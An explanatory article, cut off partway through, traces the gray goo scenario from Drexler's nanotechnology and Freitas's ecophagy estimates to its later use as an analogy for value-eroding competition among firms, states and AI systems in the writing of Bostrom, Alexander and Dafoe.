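# Gray goo as an analogy for runaway competition in AI

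## What was the gray goo scenario?

Gray goo is a hypothetical catastrophe in which self-copying machines, each too small to see, turn the living world into more of themselves. The name comes from K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter molecule by molecule. Drexler was mostly hopeful about nanotechnology and gave the disaster only a few paragraphs. Nobody has built such a machine. According to the web note *Nanotechnology* (1995), revised in July 2026, molecular technology does exist, but as a wet and messy kind of chemistry, very different from the tiny mechanical devices Drexler had in mind. By 2004, Drexler had come to believe that molecular manufacturing could do without self-copying machines, according to the news report *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). Later writers used the phrase as an analogy for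 economies, and then for AI, in which competition has removed whatever does not help competitors win.

### Assemblers and replicators

Cells already contain programmable machines. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes protein, links amino acids in the order that a strand of RNA encodes. Drexler proposed a sturdier, molecule-sized machine that works on the same plan, which he called an assembler. It would hold a workpiece and bond atoms to it a few at a time, following a stored program. Protein machines fail when they dry out or get too hot, but an assembler could work in diamond, metal or ceramic. It could put atoms into nearly any stable arrangement, including a second assembler.

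A replicator is anything, such as a bacterium, that makes copies of itself from materials around it. Drexler takes the word from the zoologist Richard Dawkins. To become a replicator, an assembler also needs a tape of instructions, a reader for the tape, machinery to prepare raw chemicals and probably a small computer. Drexler adds up these parts and gets fewer than 150 million atoms, then allows a billion to be safe. At a million atoms per second, the whole apparatus would copy itself in a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is about what a bacterium needs under good conditions.

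Each copy also builds copies, so the population doubles 36 times in ten hours and reaches more than 68 billion (2³⁶), whereas the original machine working alone would make only 36 copies. The population would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two, "if the bottle of chemicals hadn't run dry long before". Drexler welcomed this growth because it meant that assemblers could be made cheaply and by the ton, and he describes a vat of them growing a rocket engine in under a day.

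The dangerous replicators would be those that could feed outdoors, unlike replicators in a vat, which depend on what their owners supply. Drexler imagines artificial "plants" with "leaves" no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s. These would still crowd out real plants and cover the land with foliage that no animal could eat. He also imagines tough, omnivorous "bacteria" that blow about like pollen, multiply quickly and reduce the biosphere to dust within days.

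Drexler argues that engineers could outdo organisms despite life's three billion years of refinement, just as jets outfly falcons. He reasons that evolution moves by small changes. The cell's machinery makes only protein, and a living lineage cannot shut down to install a better system, as a factory sometimes can. Life has therefore stayed with one family of materials, while an engineer can start from another.

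That reply is not enough to support the scenario. A jet outflies a falcon but cannot feed itself or breed, and gray goo would have to do everything at once. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote a list of five abilities that one tiny device would have to combine: moving about, keeping out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light, carrying a full set of blueprints, breaking down whatever it meets, and building from the results. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which drew up the list, concluded that nobody would make such a device by accident, though making one on purpose does not seem to violate the laws of physics.

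### Winning and being worth something

The goo would not have to be gray or gooey. Drexler chose the name to emphasize that machines able to wipe out all life might still be "less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass". He wrote that beating every rival in evolutionary competition "need not make them valuable".

The remark distinguishes evolutionary superiority from value. Something is superior in the evolutionary sense if it leaves more copies than its rivals, and valuable if it is worth having in the world, by whatever standard one uses for forests, music or people. Gray goo is superior but not valuable, because nothing outcompetes it and nobody has any reason to be glad that it exists. People can easily mistake superiority for a sign of value because evolution, which selects only for success at copying, has produced whales, redwoods and human minds.

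A contest can produce such a winner through selection, in which variants that spread faster, or are kept more often, make up a growing share of the whole. Drexler illustrates this with experiments by the biochemist Sol Spiegelman, who put RNA molecules into a test tube with RNA subunits and a viral protein that copies RNA. The protein makes copying errors, which produce variants, some of which are copied faster than others. When the subunits run out, the experimenter moves a sample to a fresh tube, where the variants that did best in the last round start out more common.

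Small advantages in copying speed add up quickly. If one variant copies itself 10 percent faster, it doubles 110 times while its rivals double 100 times, and the ten extra doublings multiply its share about a thousandfold. The tube ends up full of one kind of molecule, 220 subunits long, whatever RNA the experimenter starts with. The RNA of a working virus has about 4,500 subunits because it also has to direct the building of the proteins that get it out of one bacterium and into the next, which gives it no advantage in the tube.

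Drexler gives two further cases which show that this result doesn't hold for selection in general. When experimenters add an enzyme that cuts up RNA, the winning molecules copy more slowly but fold into a protected shape. Dog breeders have practiced selection for thousands of years by choosing which puppies to keep, and have produced greyhounds and Saint Bernards. What selection favors depends on what counts as success, which in dog breeding is decided by human taste. The experiment also produces a single winner partly because the molecules interact so little. Drexler points out that if they strongly helped or attacked one another, the outcome could look more like an ecology, with many kinds living side by side. The gray goo scenario resembles the basic experiment, without these complications, on the scale of the biosphere.

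### How fast unlimited growth would go

Drexler's "matter of days" was a guess. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) made a first attempt to calculate the time. "Ecophagy" means the eating of an ecology, and "biovorous" means life-eating. Freitas, who worked at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, first considered what the machines would consume. Ordinary rock holds very little carbon and hardly any usable energy. Living things hold both, so machines built largely of carbon would use them as raw material. The biosphere weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg and is about 23 percent carbon, which limits the final mass of the machines to about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg.

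At the other end of the calculation stands a single replicator of 70 million atoms, with a mass of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. Freitas takes this to be about as simple as an omnivorous machine could get. For growth without limits he uses the standard exponential formula

M(t) = M₀ · e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the starting mass, t the time elapsed and τ the time constant, the time in which the mass grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. With τ at 100 seconds, which Freitas considers reasonable for so small a machine, the mass doubles every 69 seconds. Getting from 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ to 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg means multiplying by about 7 × 10³², which takes 109 doublings. The total comes to about 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

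For nearly all of that time, there is nothing to see. Ten doublings before the end, or less than twelve minutes, the machines have reached only a thousandth of their final mass. They make half of it in the last 69 seconds. A defender who waited for visible damage would have almost no time left to act, and much of the fear of gray goo comes from this feature of exponential growth.

### What would slow it down

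The two-hour figure assumes that every machine always has food within reach, but a population that starts in one place has to travel. Freitas supposes that the machines drift on the wind at about 10 meters per second, so they need about 30 days to cover the globe from a single release site. The time falls with the square root of the number of sites, so a hundred evenly spaced sites cut it to 3 days, ten thousand to 6 hours and a million to 40 minutes. Distance would therefore slow machines that escaped from one laboratory by accident far more than machines that an attacker released across the whole planet.

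The supply of raw materials would also slow replication. The nanomachine designs of the time called for eight main elements, which living things do not contain in the right proportions. Sulfur is the worst case, making up between 3.65 and 7.98 percent of those designs by weight but only about 0.2 percent of a human body, and even less of the Earth's crust. A machine that had to wait for enough sulfur would copy itself up to 41 times more slowly, which would stretch two hours to three or four days. A lack of iron limits the growth of plankton in the open ocean in the same way. Freitas does not rely heavily on this limit, since a better design might need less of whatever is scarce. He saw the highest near-term risk in a machine much simpler than an omnivore, one able to consume a single uniform and widespread material, such as tire rubber or the tar in asphalt.

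Waste heat is harder to eliminate by design. Rearranging chemical bonds takes energy, which ends up as heat. Freitas adopts Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of nanomachinery would release about 100 megajoules. The last doubling would release the most heat, because it would build as much machinery as all the earlier doublings combined. Freitas assumes it would release up to 100 megajoules for every kilogram of the biosphere, or about 5 × 10²³ joules in all. Sunlight reaches the Earth at a rate of 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. If the last doubling took 100 seconds, the machines would give off heat at nearly 30,000 times that rate, and they would burn up along with the biomass they were consuming.

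So the machines have to slow down. In Freitas's simple model, which leaves out greenhouse gases, sunlight alone keeps the Earth's surface at 281 kelvin, or 8°C. To hold the extra warming to 4°C, the goo can add only about 10¹⁶ watts, some 6 percent of what the sun provides. Dividing 5 × 10²³ joules by 10¹⁶ watts gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, and this is the source of the 20 months that Freitas names for a goo that stays near the threshold of detection. Goo that can stand more heat can finish sooner:

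| Surface temperature | Shortest possible last doubling | What happens at that temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12°C) | about 20 months | warming of about 4°C |
| 300 K (27°C) | about 4 months | warming of about 19°C |
| 373 K (100°C) | about 12 days | water boils |
| 500 K (227°C) | about 3½ days | wood and paper can catch fire |
| 2,000 K (1,727°C) | about 17 minutes | sapphire, a likely building material, is close to softening |

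By Freitas's own figures, the 20 months he gives for the whole conversion cover only the last doubling. Once the machines reach the heat limit, they can release only a fixed amount of energy per second. Each doubling needs twice as much energy as the one before, so it takes twice as long. The earlier doublings in this phase add up to about another 20 months, which brings the total to a little over three years. If the surface can warm to 300 kelvin, the goo grows freely for under two hours and reaches the limit when it weighs only a hundred-thousandth as much as the biosphere. The remaining 17 or so doublings take seven months.

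Burning the entire biosphere would release about 10²³ joules. Spread evenly through sea and land, that heat would raise the temperature by only about a hundredth of a degree. But the machines would sit on leaves and soil, surrounded by a layer of still air, which insulates well. Freitas calculates that if the heat stayed in the machines and the living matter under them, it would warm them by roughly 5,000 degrees.

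Faster goo is easier to detect because it gives off more heat, which satellites can measure. In a variant Freitas calls gray plankton, the machines first multiply on the seabed, feeding on the methane stored there, and only later invade the land. Instruments available in 2000 could have detected the warmer water once the machines weighed about 20 million kilograms worldwide, when they had used less than a billionth of the carbon available to them. Slower goo would be harder to detect, but plants would grow back as it spread. Freitas estimates that it would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 percent of the biosphere every year just to outpace the regrowth.

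The weak point in this reassurance is the figure of 100 megajoules. The time needed is proportional to it, so a machine a thousand times more efficient could finish its last doubling in a thousandth of the time, about 1,000 seconds, without boiling the water around it. Drexler thought such efficiency might be possible in theory. Freitas knew of no design that came near it, and plants and microbes, after eons of evolution, still use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. Heat slows the goo but does not stop it, which gives people time to respond if they are watching and have a defense ready. Freitas names this readiness as the most important limit.

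### Crowding, slack and the number of rivals

If nothing else stops them, replicators multiply until they run out of a resource they need. In Malthusian competition, numbers grow until each competitor has only just enough to survive. The term refers to Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until the food supply limits it. Food stalls on a busy street can compete this way, with people opening new stalls until the average one barely earns its owner a living.

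As competition grows, the owners lose their slack, the spare resources that let a competitor do things that do not help it win. The first stall on the street can close on Sundays, or keep an unpopular soup on the menu because the cook likes it. When there are thirty stalls and no margin, the owner has to drop the soup. Gray goo has no slack, and the RNA arithmetic helps explain why. After a hundred generations, a replicator that spent roughly a tenth of its effort on anything besides copying would be about a thousandfold behind rivals that did nothing but copy.

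How much slack survives also depends on the number of competitors. A singleton is a single decision-maker with no serious rival, such as a world government or one dominant AI. In a multipolar world, several powerful agents compete and none dominates. The sole owner of a lake is a small-scale singleton, who can leave enough fish to breed or drain the lake for building land without a competitor forcing the choice. Five companies fishing the same lake are in a multipolar world. Each may want the fish to last, but has to consider what the other four will take.

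## What did the nanotechnology debate fear from competition, and what came of it?

People who worried about nanotechnology feared an accident and an arms race. In the accident, known as gray goo, self-replicating machines would escape and feed on the living world. In the arms race, states would use molecular factories to produce weapons so quickly that none would dare to wait. Films and novels took up the accident, while specialists came to worry more about the arms race. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called the gray goo scenario, which he had named, "an obsolete distraction". By then he thought the chief danger was what people would choose to do with powerful technology while competing for wealth and military advantage.

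### Factories instead of free-living machines

Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, explained the change of mind in *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004). A replicator of the 1986 kind has to carry everything it needs to copy itself. A nanofactory divides the work among a great many tiny devices inside a box, perhaps the size of a desktop printer. Each device performs one step, conveyors carry the parts along, and larger devices join small parts into bigger ones until the object is finished. The owner supplies prepared chemicals, power and instructions. No single device inside can copy itself or operate outdoors.

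Phoenix and Drexler pointed out that gray goo would need abilities a nanofactory has no use for, such as moving about, living off natural resources and changing by small mutations. An engineer would have to add these on purpose, with great difficulty and little to gain. Phoenix and Drexler did not call goo impossible, and they wanted a ban on building anything like it. But they worried more about enormous quantities of weapons that do not copy themselves, which would be easier to build than goo and more likely to attract funding.

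Exponential growth is possible even without free-living replicators, because one nanofactory can make the parts for another. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015) records Drexler's estimate that a factory about a meter across could make the parts for a second in roughly 1,000 seconds, given enough energy and cooling. (One of Open Philanthropy's two interviewers was Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic.) Drexler had given the same copying time for a single replicator in 1986. Unlike goo, which would grow wherever it found food, a factory grows only when its owner supplies and instructs it, so the competition to worry about is between the owners.

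Drexler came to regret the name "gray goo". He still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits of nanotechnology without a worst case, but he wished he had picked a "less appealingly alliterative term". He suggested that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less notice. He also wished he had started earlier to describe a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet, because it is hard to imagine such a machine swarming over the countryside.

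### Why rough equals would race

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland had made the fullest argument about the arms race earlier, in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud was mainly concerned with how fast a country could produce arms of every kind. Exotic weapons seemed less important to Gubrud. A self-copying germ that killed people with certain genes would endanger its makers, and it would not stop an enemy whose machines could fight without people.

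Gubrud assumes production systems that copy themselves in about fifteen minutes. Within hours, they use up whatever matter and energy they can get, then build a second set of machines, which make the weapons. A mature system might complete the build-up in about a day, though he expects early versions to be slower and to need special vats and chemicals.

Now suppose that two countries of about equal strength have such systems and distrust each other. Each can multiply its forces at very low cost, and each knows that the other can too. If both double their forces every T hours, and one of them starts d hours late, then for as long as both are growing the early starter is ahead by a factor of

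2^(d/T)

If the doubling time T is a quarter of an hour, a side that starts one hour late is outnumbered 16 to 1, and a side that starts two hours late is outnumbered 256 to 1. Gubrud thought that even an advantage of a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack.

The lead would not last, because growth slows when supplies run low and the latecomer then catches up as far as its own resources allow. This makes the situation more dangerous, because the leader has only a short time to use its advantage. Gubrud described a weaker country that tries to make up for its handicap by starting in secret and then, once its enemies notice, feels compelled to attack before they catch up. A superpower that sees a competitor catching up could feel the same pressure, even if neither country wants a war. Gubrud doubted that any country would ever gain a crushing lead, but he called the fear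 of one "the most compelling reason to expect a nanotechnic arms race".

Even if both sides got through the build-up without fighting, each would still have a reason to strike first. No border keeps forces apart in the oceans or in orbit, so the two sides' small weapons would mingle there in huge numbers. An attacker could order its weapons to fire everywhere at once, but the victim's order to fire back would be delayed by the speed of light and by the time needed to process and relay it. As the number of weapons grew, each would be closer to its nearest enemy, so a first strike would land sooner and surprise would become more valuable. Tiny sensors spread through the sea would also make it impossible to hide missile submarines, whose ability to hide had helped to keep the peace during the Cold War.

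Nuclear weapons complicate the argument. Gubrud thought that automated digging could provide deep shelters for a whole population within days, and that factories could supply almost any number of interceptors, so a war between great powers might start to look winnable. But the same factories could make millions of nuclear warheads. He conceded that this ought to deter anyone, but doubted that it would be enough in such a tense confrontation. His case for a pressure to strike early is weaker because it depends on guesses about weapons that nobody has designed, whereas the pressure to start early follows from simple arithmetic once production is fast enough.

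Mike Treder, a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, also argued in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005) that trade would no longer restrain countries from war. Countries able to make everything they need from local materials would have less reason to stay on good terms with their suppliers and customers. He also expected secrecy to be easier than with nuclear weapons, which take a large industrial effort that outsiders can track. A country with nanofactories could test designs cheaply and then produce a vast arsenal overnight, so its neighbors could never be sure how strong it would be the next week.

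Gubrud was more hopeful about inspection. A laboratory may be easy to hide, but he was mainly concerned with weapons produced in large quantities, and countries could let one another check that nobody was making them. Without such an arrangement, they would be in a negative-sum race, which leaves every participant worse off than an available agreement would. He wanted the monitoring to be in place before any crisis, along with a treaty against weapons in space. He thought only "a single global regime" for security could provide safety in the long run. That comes close to a singleton, although he wanted countries to keep their own local laws.

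Gubrud applied most of this to AI as well. He already used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" for systems that match or surpass the human brain and can replace people anywhere in industry or war. He argued that people had set the pace of the Cold War arms race, and that people get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars. Once computers could take over their work, a state could have a war machine that obeyed "without delay or resistance", even if nobody built an assembler.

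A short delay would matter less without molecular assemblers. A fully automated industry could in principle copy itself, but Gubrud expected ordinary factories to take much longer to do so than molecular ones. If their output took a year to double, a month's delay would put a country only 6 percent behind. Most of the instability in an AI arms race without assemblers would have to come from something else, such as the speed at which machines could design new weapons.

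### Calls to give the technology up

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, drew the most drastic conclusion from such dangers. His essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in *Wired* in April 2000, described nanotechnology, robotics and genetics as threats to human survival. According to Treder, Joy wanted the whole world to give up the dangerous technologies, and he wanted this enforced.

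Treder's organization called a ban "impractical and probably impossible". China, Europe and Japan all had nanotechnology programs, and progress in computing, biotechnology and microscopy was making the work cheaper every year, so a ban would almost certainly fail somewhere. Treder objected more strongly that a successful ban would deny or delay clean water, cheap energy and an end to most poverty. He was just as critical of waiting to see what happened, which he thought would lead to catastrophe.

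The Center's own proposal, in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003), was a fairly large, self-contained factory under central control. Many people could use such factories, but not to make whatever they liked. This would deal with accidents and private misuse but do less about an arms race, since a government that controls the factories can still order weapons from them.

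Drexler not only rejected a ban but argued that the danger was a reason to hurry. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters in which Drexler wrote that the risk of abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies imperative. Failing to develop molecular manufacturing in a competitive world, he wrote, would be "equivalent to unilateral disarmament". Any government can reason this way about its rivals, and if they all do, the result is the race that Gubrud described. By 2015, Drexler was recommending that countries develop the technology openly and cooperatively. Open Philanthropy's notes also record his worry that a debate centered on arms control would make people think of the technology as a weapon, when it might relieve some of the shortages that countries fight over.

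### The dispute over whether assemblers could work

All of this assumed that somebody could build the machines. Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996, thought this was impossible. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he argued that an assembler would need more "fingers" to control all the atoms around a reaction than there was room for. He called this the fat fingers problem. He also argued that the atoms would stick to the fingers and be hard to release, which he called the sticky fingers problem.

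Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and that ribosomes build proteins precisely without them. In the 2003 letters, Smalley accepted the example but argued that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, and that the chemistry of living things cannot produce steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. He concluded that a wet assembler could make little beyond "the meat and bone of biology", while a dry one would require a kind of chemistry that had eluded scientists for centuries.

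Drexler answered that a dry machine could control reactions by position. In a beaker, molecules meet at random, so a chemist has to choose ones that react only in the right places. A machine that holds the molecules can bring two together at a chosen spot and keep everything else away, which prevents most unwanted reactions. Smalley did not deny that pushing molecules together would cause a reaction, but said that "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He suspected that very few reactions could be controlled this way.

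Drexler and Smalley mainly disagreed about how long that list was, and neither had the experiments to settle it. Drexler relied on calculations from his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), and Smalley on a chemist's sense of how reactions go wrong. They also disagreed about who was harming the field. "You and people around you have scared our children," Smalley told Drexler. He had recently read thirty essays by Houston schoolchildren. Nearly half of them thought self-copying "nanobots" were possible, and most were deeply worried.

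### How the subject lost its funding

In the United States, Smalley's side prevailed on funding. Drexler (2006) reports in *Engines of Creation 2.0* that molecular manufacturing became "a taboo subject for a decade". By his account, researchers who worked on coatings, fine particles and small transistors had adopted the word "nanotechnology" because it attracted interest and funds. They could not deliver what the public expected and did not want to be associated with goo, so it suited them to call the whole idea nonsense. The organizers of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a multibillion-dollar federal program that started in 2001, invited no speaker and spent no money that might suggest the idea deserved study.

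Drexler was writing about his own exclusion, so his account of other people's motives calls for some caution. Other sources support his account of the lack of money. A National Research Council committee reviewed his technical work in 2006 and concluded that scientists could calculate what such systems might do but could not predict it with confidence, and it recommended funding experiments. The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, later reported that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, including the experiments the committee had recommended. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), which uses a newer name for molecular manufacturing, found that the subject received little explicit attention at universities, although related fields such as DNA nanotechnology were active.

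### Why no race began

Nobody built an assembler, and no state raced to get one. Gubrud expected a race to begin once assemblers seemed to be within reach of, say, a five-year effort. In 1997 he wrote that there was no race because "no one is even close". He also predicted, roughly correctly, that skepticism would hold back spending unless a compelling threat appeared, like the one that had driven the American atomic bomb project. Assemblers never seemed that close, so nobody knows whether he was right about what would follow.

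The episode also doesn't show that rivals can hold back from a dangerous technology. No country signed a treaty against assemblers or took Joy's advice. Most of the American officials who declined to fund the work believed it could not succeed, so they didn't think they were giving anything up.

Fear of gray goo may have delayed the arms race, if Drexler is right that the image embarrassed funders into dropping the subject. But the taboo he describes was American, and programs in Europe and Asia at a similar technical level did not produce an assembler either. Drexler would reply that building one would take a large coordinated project, which nobody anywhere attempted. Even so, if assemblers had been easy to build, a taboo in one country would hardly have prevented their development.

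### Where the technology stands

The closest work to Drexler's original idea now comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's team places carbon on silicon two atoms at a time. A scanning tunneling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a surface and measures a tiny electric current. The Ottawa team inverts this arrangement, using molecules standing upright on a surface as the tips and building on a flat silicon chip above them.

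Each molecule carries a pair of carbon atoms under a protective cap of iodine. The researchers knock two hydrogen atoms off the chip, which leaves two reactive spots, and remove the iodine cap. They then switch off the voltage and bring the molecule and the chip together in steps of 50 trillionths of a meter. The carbon bonds to the silicon. When the researchers pull the two surfaces apart, the carbon breaks away from its carrier and stays on the chip.

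The first pair of atoms landed correctly in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. The team could place a second pair beside it 97 percent of the time. Extending each pair into a chain of four atoms worked in 92 percent of attempts for the first chain and 84 percent for the second. These results count against Smalley's expectation that pushing molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, since the right one happened most of the time without water or an enzyme. They give little indication of how many reactions will turn out to work.

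All of this takes place at 4 kelvin, or about −269°C, and the largest pattern the team shows contains 18 carbon atoms. Drexler allowed a billion atoms for his 1986 replicator, about 56 million times as many. With a 97 percent success rate per step and no way to repair mistakes, a sequence of a hundred steps would come out perfect about one time in twenty. Posch (2026), in *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM*, called the work another step closer to a molecular assembler, but not yet one. The Canadian government and a banknote printer fund the work, and Cowie and colleagues have in mind uses in electronics and quantum devices.

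Other laboratories are getting faster at moving atoms without building anything like a factory. MIT (2026) announced that researchers there and at Oak Ridge National Laboratory could move tens of thousands of individual atoms inside a material within minutes. Most earlier methods were slow and moved atoms only across a surface. According to *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule* (Adrien, 2026), Oak Ridge also put an AI system in charge of such work, and it spent more than 25 hours moving molecules one by one to make a structure with electronic properties chosen in advance.

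AI is advancing quickly while assemblers remain far off, and Gubrud thought it more dangerous for assemblers to come after advanced AI than before it. He thought people would have time to get used to an industry that can copy itself if assemblers came early, but that after advanced AI, the step from the first breakthrough to full-scale use would probably be too quick to control.

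## How did gray goo become a picture of where competition ends?

Drexler's gray goo destroys what people value by consuming it. In later writers' version, firms, states or machine minds give up whatever slows them down, and those that refuse fall behind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made most of this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), ten years before the blogger Scott Alexander applied the image of gray goo to it.

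### A society with nobody in it

Bostrom argued against the belief that evolution, having produced conscious minds, will go on to produce better things. Past progress may have been luck, he wrote, and people would see a record of progress either way. If life died out early on 99.9 percent of the planets where it began, all intelligent observers would still live on the others. Even if progress was nearly inevitable up to now, it could take a wrong turn later. Bostrom set aside sudden disasters, including the misuse of nanotechnology, and futures in which life becomes simpler. He asked whether life could keep growing more complex and intelligent while everything people care about disappeared.

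Bostrom's first scenario involves uploads, computer programs that reproduce a particular person's mind from a detailed brain scan. Engineers learn to separate these minds into modules and connect modules from different people. An upload can then rent an arithmetic module instead of keeping the skill itself, later a language module, and finally one that runs its personal life. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient and are gradually outcompeted. Eventually there may be only modules and vast colonies of modules, none of them conscious. Bostrom feared a rich and highly capable society of machines that felt nothing, because nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth. He did not object to machines replacing biological people.

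The workers in his second scenario are still conscious, but they do nothing except dull, intense work, perhaps "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Humor, friendship, games and sport have disappeared because they no longer help anyone compete.

Competition has not done this already, Bostrom argues, partly because people evolved under conditions that no longer exist. A man who wanted as many children as possible would give all the sperm he could to sperm banks, and hardly anyone does. Human reproduction is also slow. A couple can have about one child a year, and each child takes some fifteen years to mature. The economy has therefore been able to grow faster than the population, which has raised average incomes. An upload could copy itself at once, and the copy would need no childhood. If the population of uploads doubled every few days, income per head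 would fall until they could no longer afford to make copies.

Bostrom claimed only that nobody has good grounds for trusting evolution to turn out well if people leave it alone. He did not predict any of these outcomes. In *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about AI far more capable than people, he returned to the technologically advanced society with no conscious inhabitants and called it "a Disneyland with no children".

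### An economy that looks like chemistry

Alexander read that passage in the book and wrote an essay about it in July 2014. He had already argued over the subject with Robin Hanson, an economist who expects a future of competing uploaded minds and thinks it might not be so bad. Alexander thought it would be terrible because he expected that minds able to edit themselves and one another under Malthusian competition would cut everything that did not raise output, including love, family, art and hobbies.

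He asked readers to grant several assumptions. Every agent competes with many others for limited resources, and ultimately for survival. The contests may last less than a microsecond, and nanomachines, or the nearest thing physically possible, do much of the work. An agent has already lost if it is worse at something without being better at something else to compensate, or if it ever passes up the most profitable action. Agents calculate profit explicitly, so they know which action that is. A head start gives an agent some freedom, but only until the agent uses it up or its rivals copy it.

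Under these assumptions, agents have no real choice, because every option except one is fatal. A few might act on principle at first, but they would die out. Alexander found this easiest to picture with agents that were tiny, extremely fast and almost entirely reflexive, which reminded him of gray goo. Someone studying a one-meter ball of it would see a patch of space with peculiar laws of physics rather than buyers and sellers, much as someone who leaves bread out sees greenish spots appear without seeing the microbes fighting.

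Different varieties of this "end-stage grey goo" would settle in empty space, asteroids and stars, because each place would favor different activities. The goo might sometimes build something large for a particular job and later dissolve it. Alexander also remarked that none of this requires literal goo. Giant factories on asteroids, with freighters traveling between them, would serve just as well, as long as competition dictated everything they did. That remark made gray goo an analogy, while keeping the part of the idea that mattered to Drexler, that the winner has no merit beyond its success in competition.

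Alexander's one faint hope was that patterns in the goo might copy themselves, as some patterns do in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The patterns might then evolve and eventually become thinking creatures that took the goo beneath them for ordinary matter. He admitted that the essay had by this point fallen into "total crackpottery", and he thought a singleton more likely than endless competition anyway.

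A reader objected that rivals would mislead one another, so no agent could know its best move. Alexander replied that each would still have to act on its best estimate. A more serious problem is that the argument assumes so much. If every departure from the most profitable action is fatal, it follows immediately that only agents that always take that action survive. Alexander chose not to defend the assumptions at length, and he did not explain how a real economy would reach the end state he described for perfect competition.

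At the end of the month, Alexander (2014) came closer to an explanation in *Meditations on Moloch*. The essay uses Moloch, an ancient god who appears in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, as a name for systems that nobody can leave, even if everyone inside hates them. In one example, rats on an island full of food have time to make art until Malthusian competition sets in. One sect then gives up art to spend more time looking for food, so slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that takes it up again soon disappears.

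People still make art, and Alexander gave four reasons for this, all of which he expected technology to weaken:

- **Spare resources.** The modern world resembles the sea floor just after a dead whale has landed on it, when there is more food than the animals nearby can eat. Programs that copy themselves could use up the surplus quickly.
- **Physical limits.** Even a cruel employer has to let workers eat and sleep, because exhausted people produce less. A robot needs neither food nor sleep.
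- **Customers and workers.** A coffee plantation has to grow coffee that people want to drink and offer wages that people will accept. Once a robot can pick the coffee more cheaply, the owner no longer has to please the pickers.
- **Coordination.** Laws and customs can hold competitors back, but Alexander doubted that people could enforce them against a superintelligent AI.

The plantation shows that competition can serve people's values as well as wear them away, depending on whose consent the competitors need.

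### Value erosion

In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020) brought the argument into policy research without mentioning goo. He started from the familiar worry that developers in a close race will cut corners on safety if being careful slows them down. The same reasoning applies to any other value that reduces competitive performance, and Dafoe called the result "value erosion". As possible examples from the global economy, he listed privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly. In the long run, he wrote, competition could lead to the spread of countries, companies or autonomous AIs that lock in bad values. He credited related ideas to Bostrom, Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had written of "greedy patterns".

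In a later handbook chapter, Dafoe (2022) gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who went to Congress with notes on how to answer if asked whether the government should break up the company. He planned to say that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies. In Dafoe's terms, by leaving Facebook intact, the country would be giving up a competitive market at home to keep its strength abroad. But Zuckerberg had an obvious interest in saying so, and the example shows that people can use competition as an excuse even where the pressure is weak.

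Dafoe also addressed the objection that technology and rivalry have so far accompanied longer, freer and richer lives. He replied that this record is shorter than it looks, since farming did not obviously improve life for the people who adopted it. The gains after the industrial revolution may have happened because machines made human labor more productive and powerful states needed educated citizens who supported them. AI could remove both conditions by doing the work itself and making rulers less dependent on public support. If Dafoe is right about the cause, the last two centuries are poor evidence about life with advanced AI, but that does not make them evidence that it will go badly.

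He was unsure whether it is good news that value erosion is slow. A gradual loss gives people more time to notice and reach an agreement, but it may never alarm them enough to reach one.

Dafoe, by then director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that a group with an advantage eventually puts pressure on all the others, which must adopt its methods or lose their resources to it. So values can disappear without any competitor going under, since a firm that copies a harsher rival may keep its name, staff and offices.

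In a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith restated the worry that because competition rewards power, which differs from goodness, trading goodness for power may improve the odds of winning. In the nightmare version, extreme competition "grinds away" consciousness, joy and the rest because they are inefficient. Carlsmith compared consciousness to vacations at a demanding job, where an employer who can find workers who don't need vacations will hire them instead. He mentioned gray goo as one way people imagine the outcome, though he suspected that this makes it sound emptier than it would be. He also thought *Meditations on Moloch* failed to distinguish races that leave everyone worse off from contests in which good values lose.

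### The argument in five premises

The competition analogy rests on an argument that is less extreme than Alexander's assumptions:

1. Competitors differ in how much they will give up to win.
2. Success brings more resources, and the successful, or their successors and imitators, go on doing what made them succeed.
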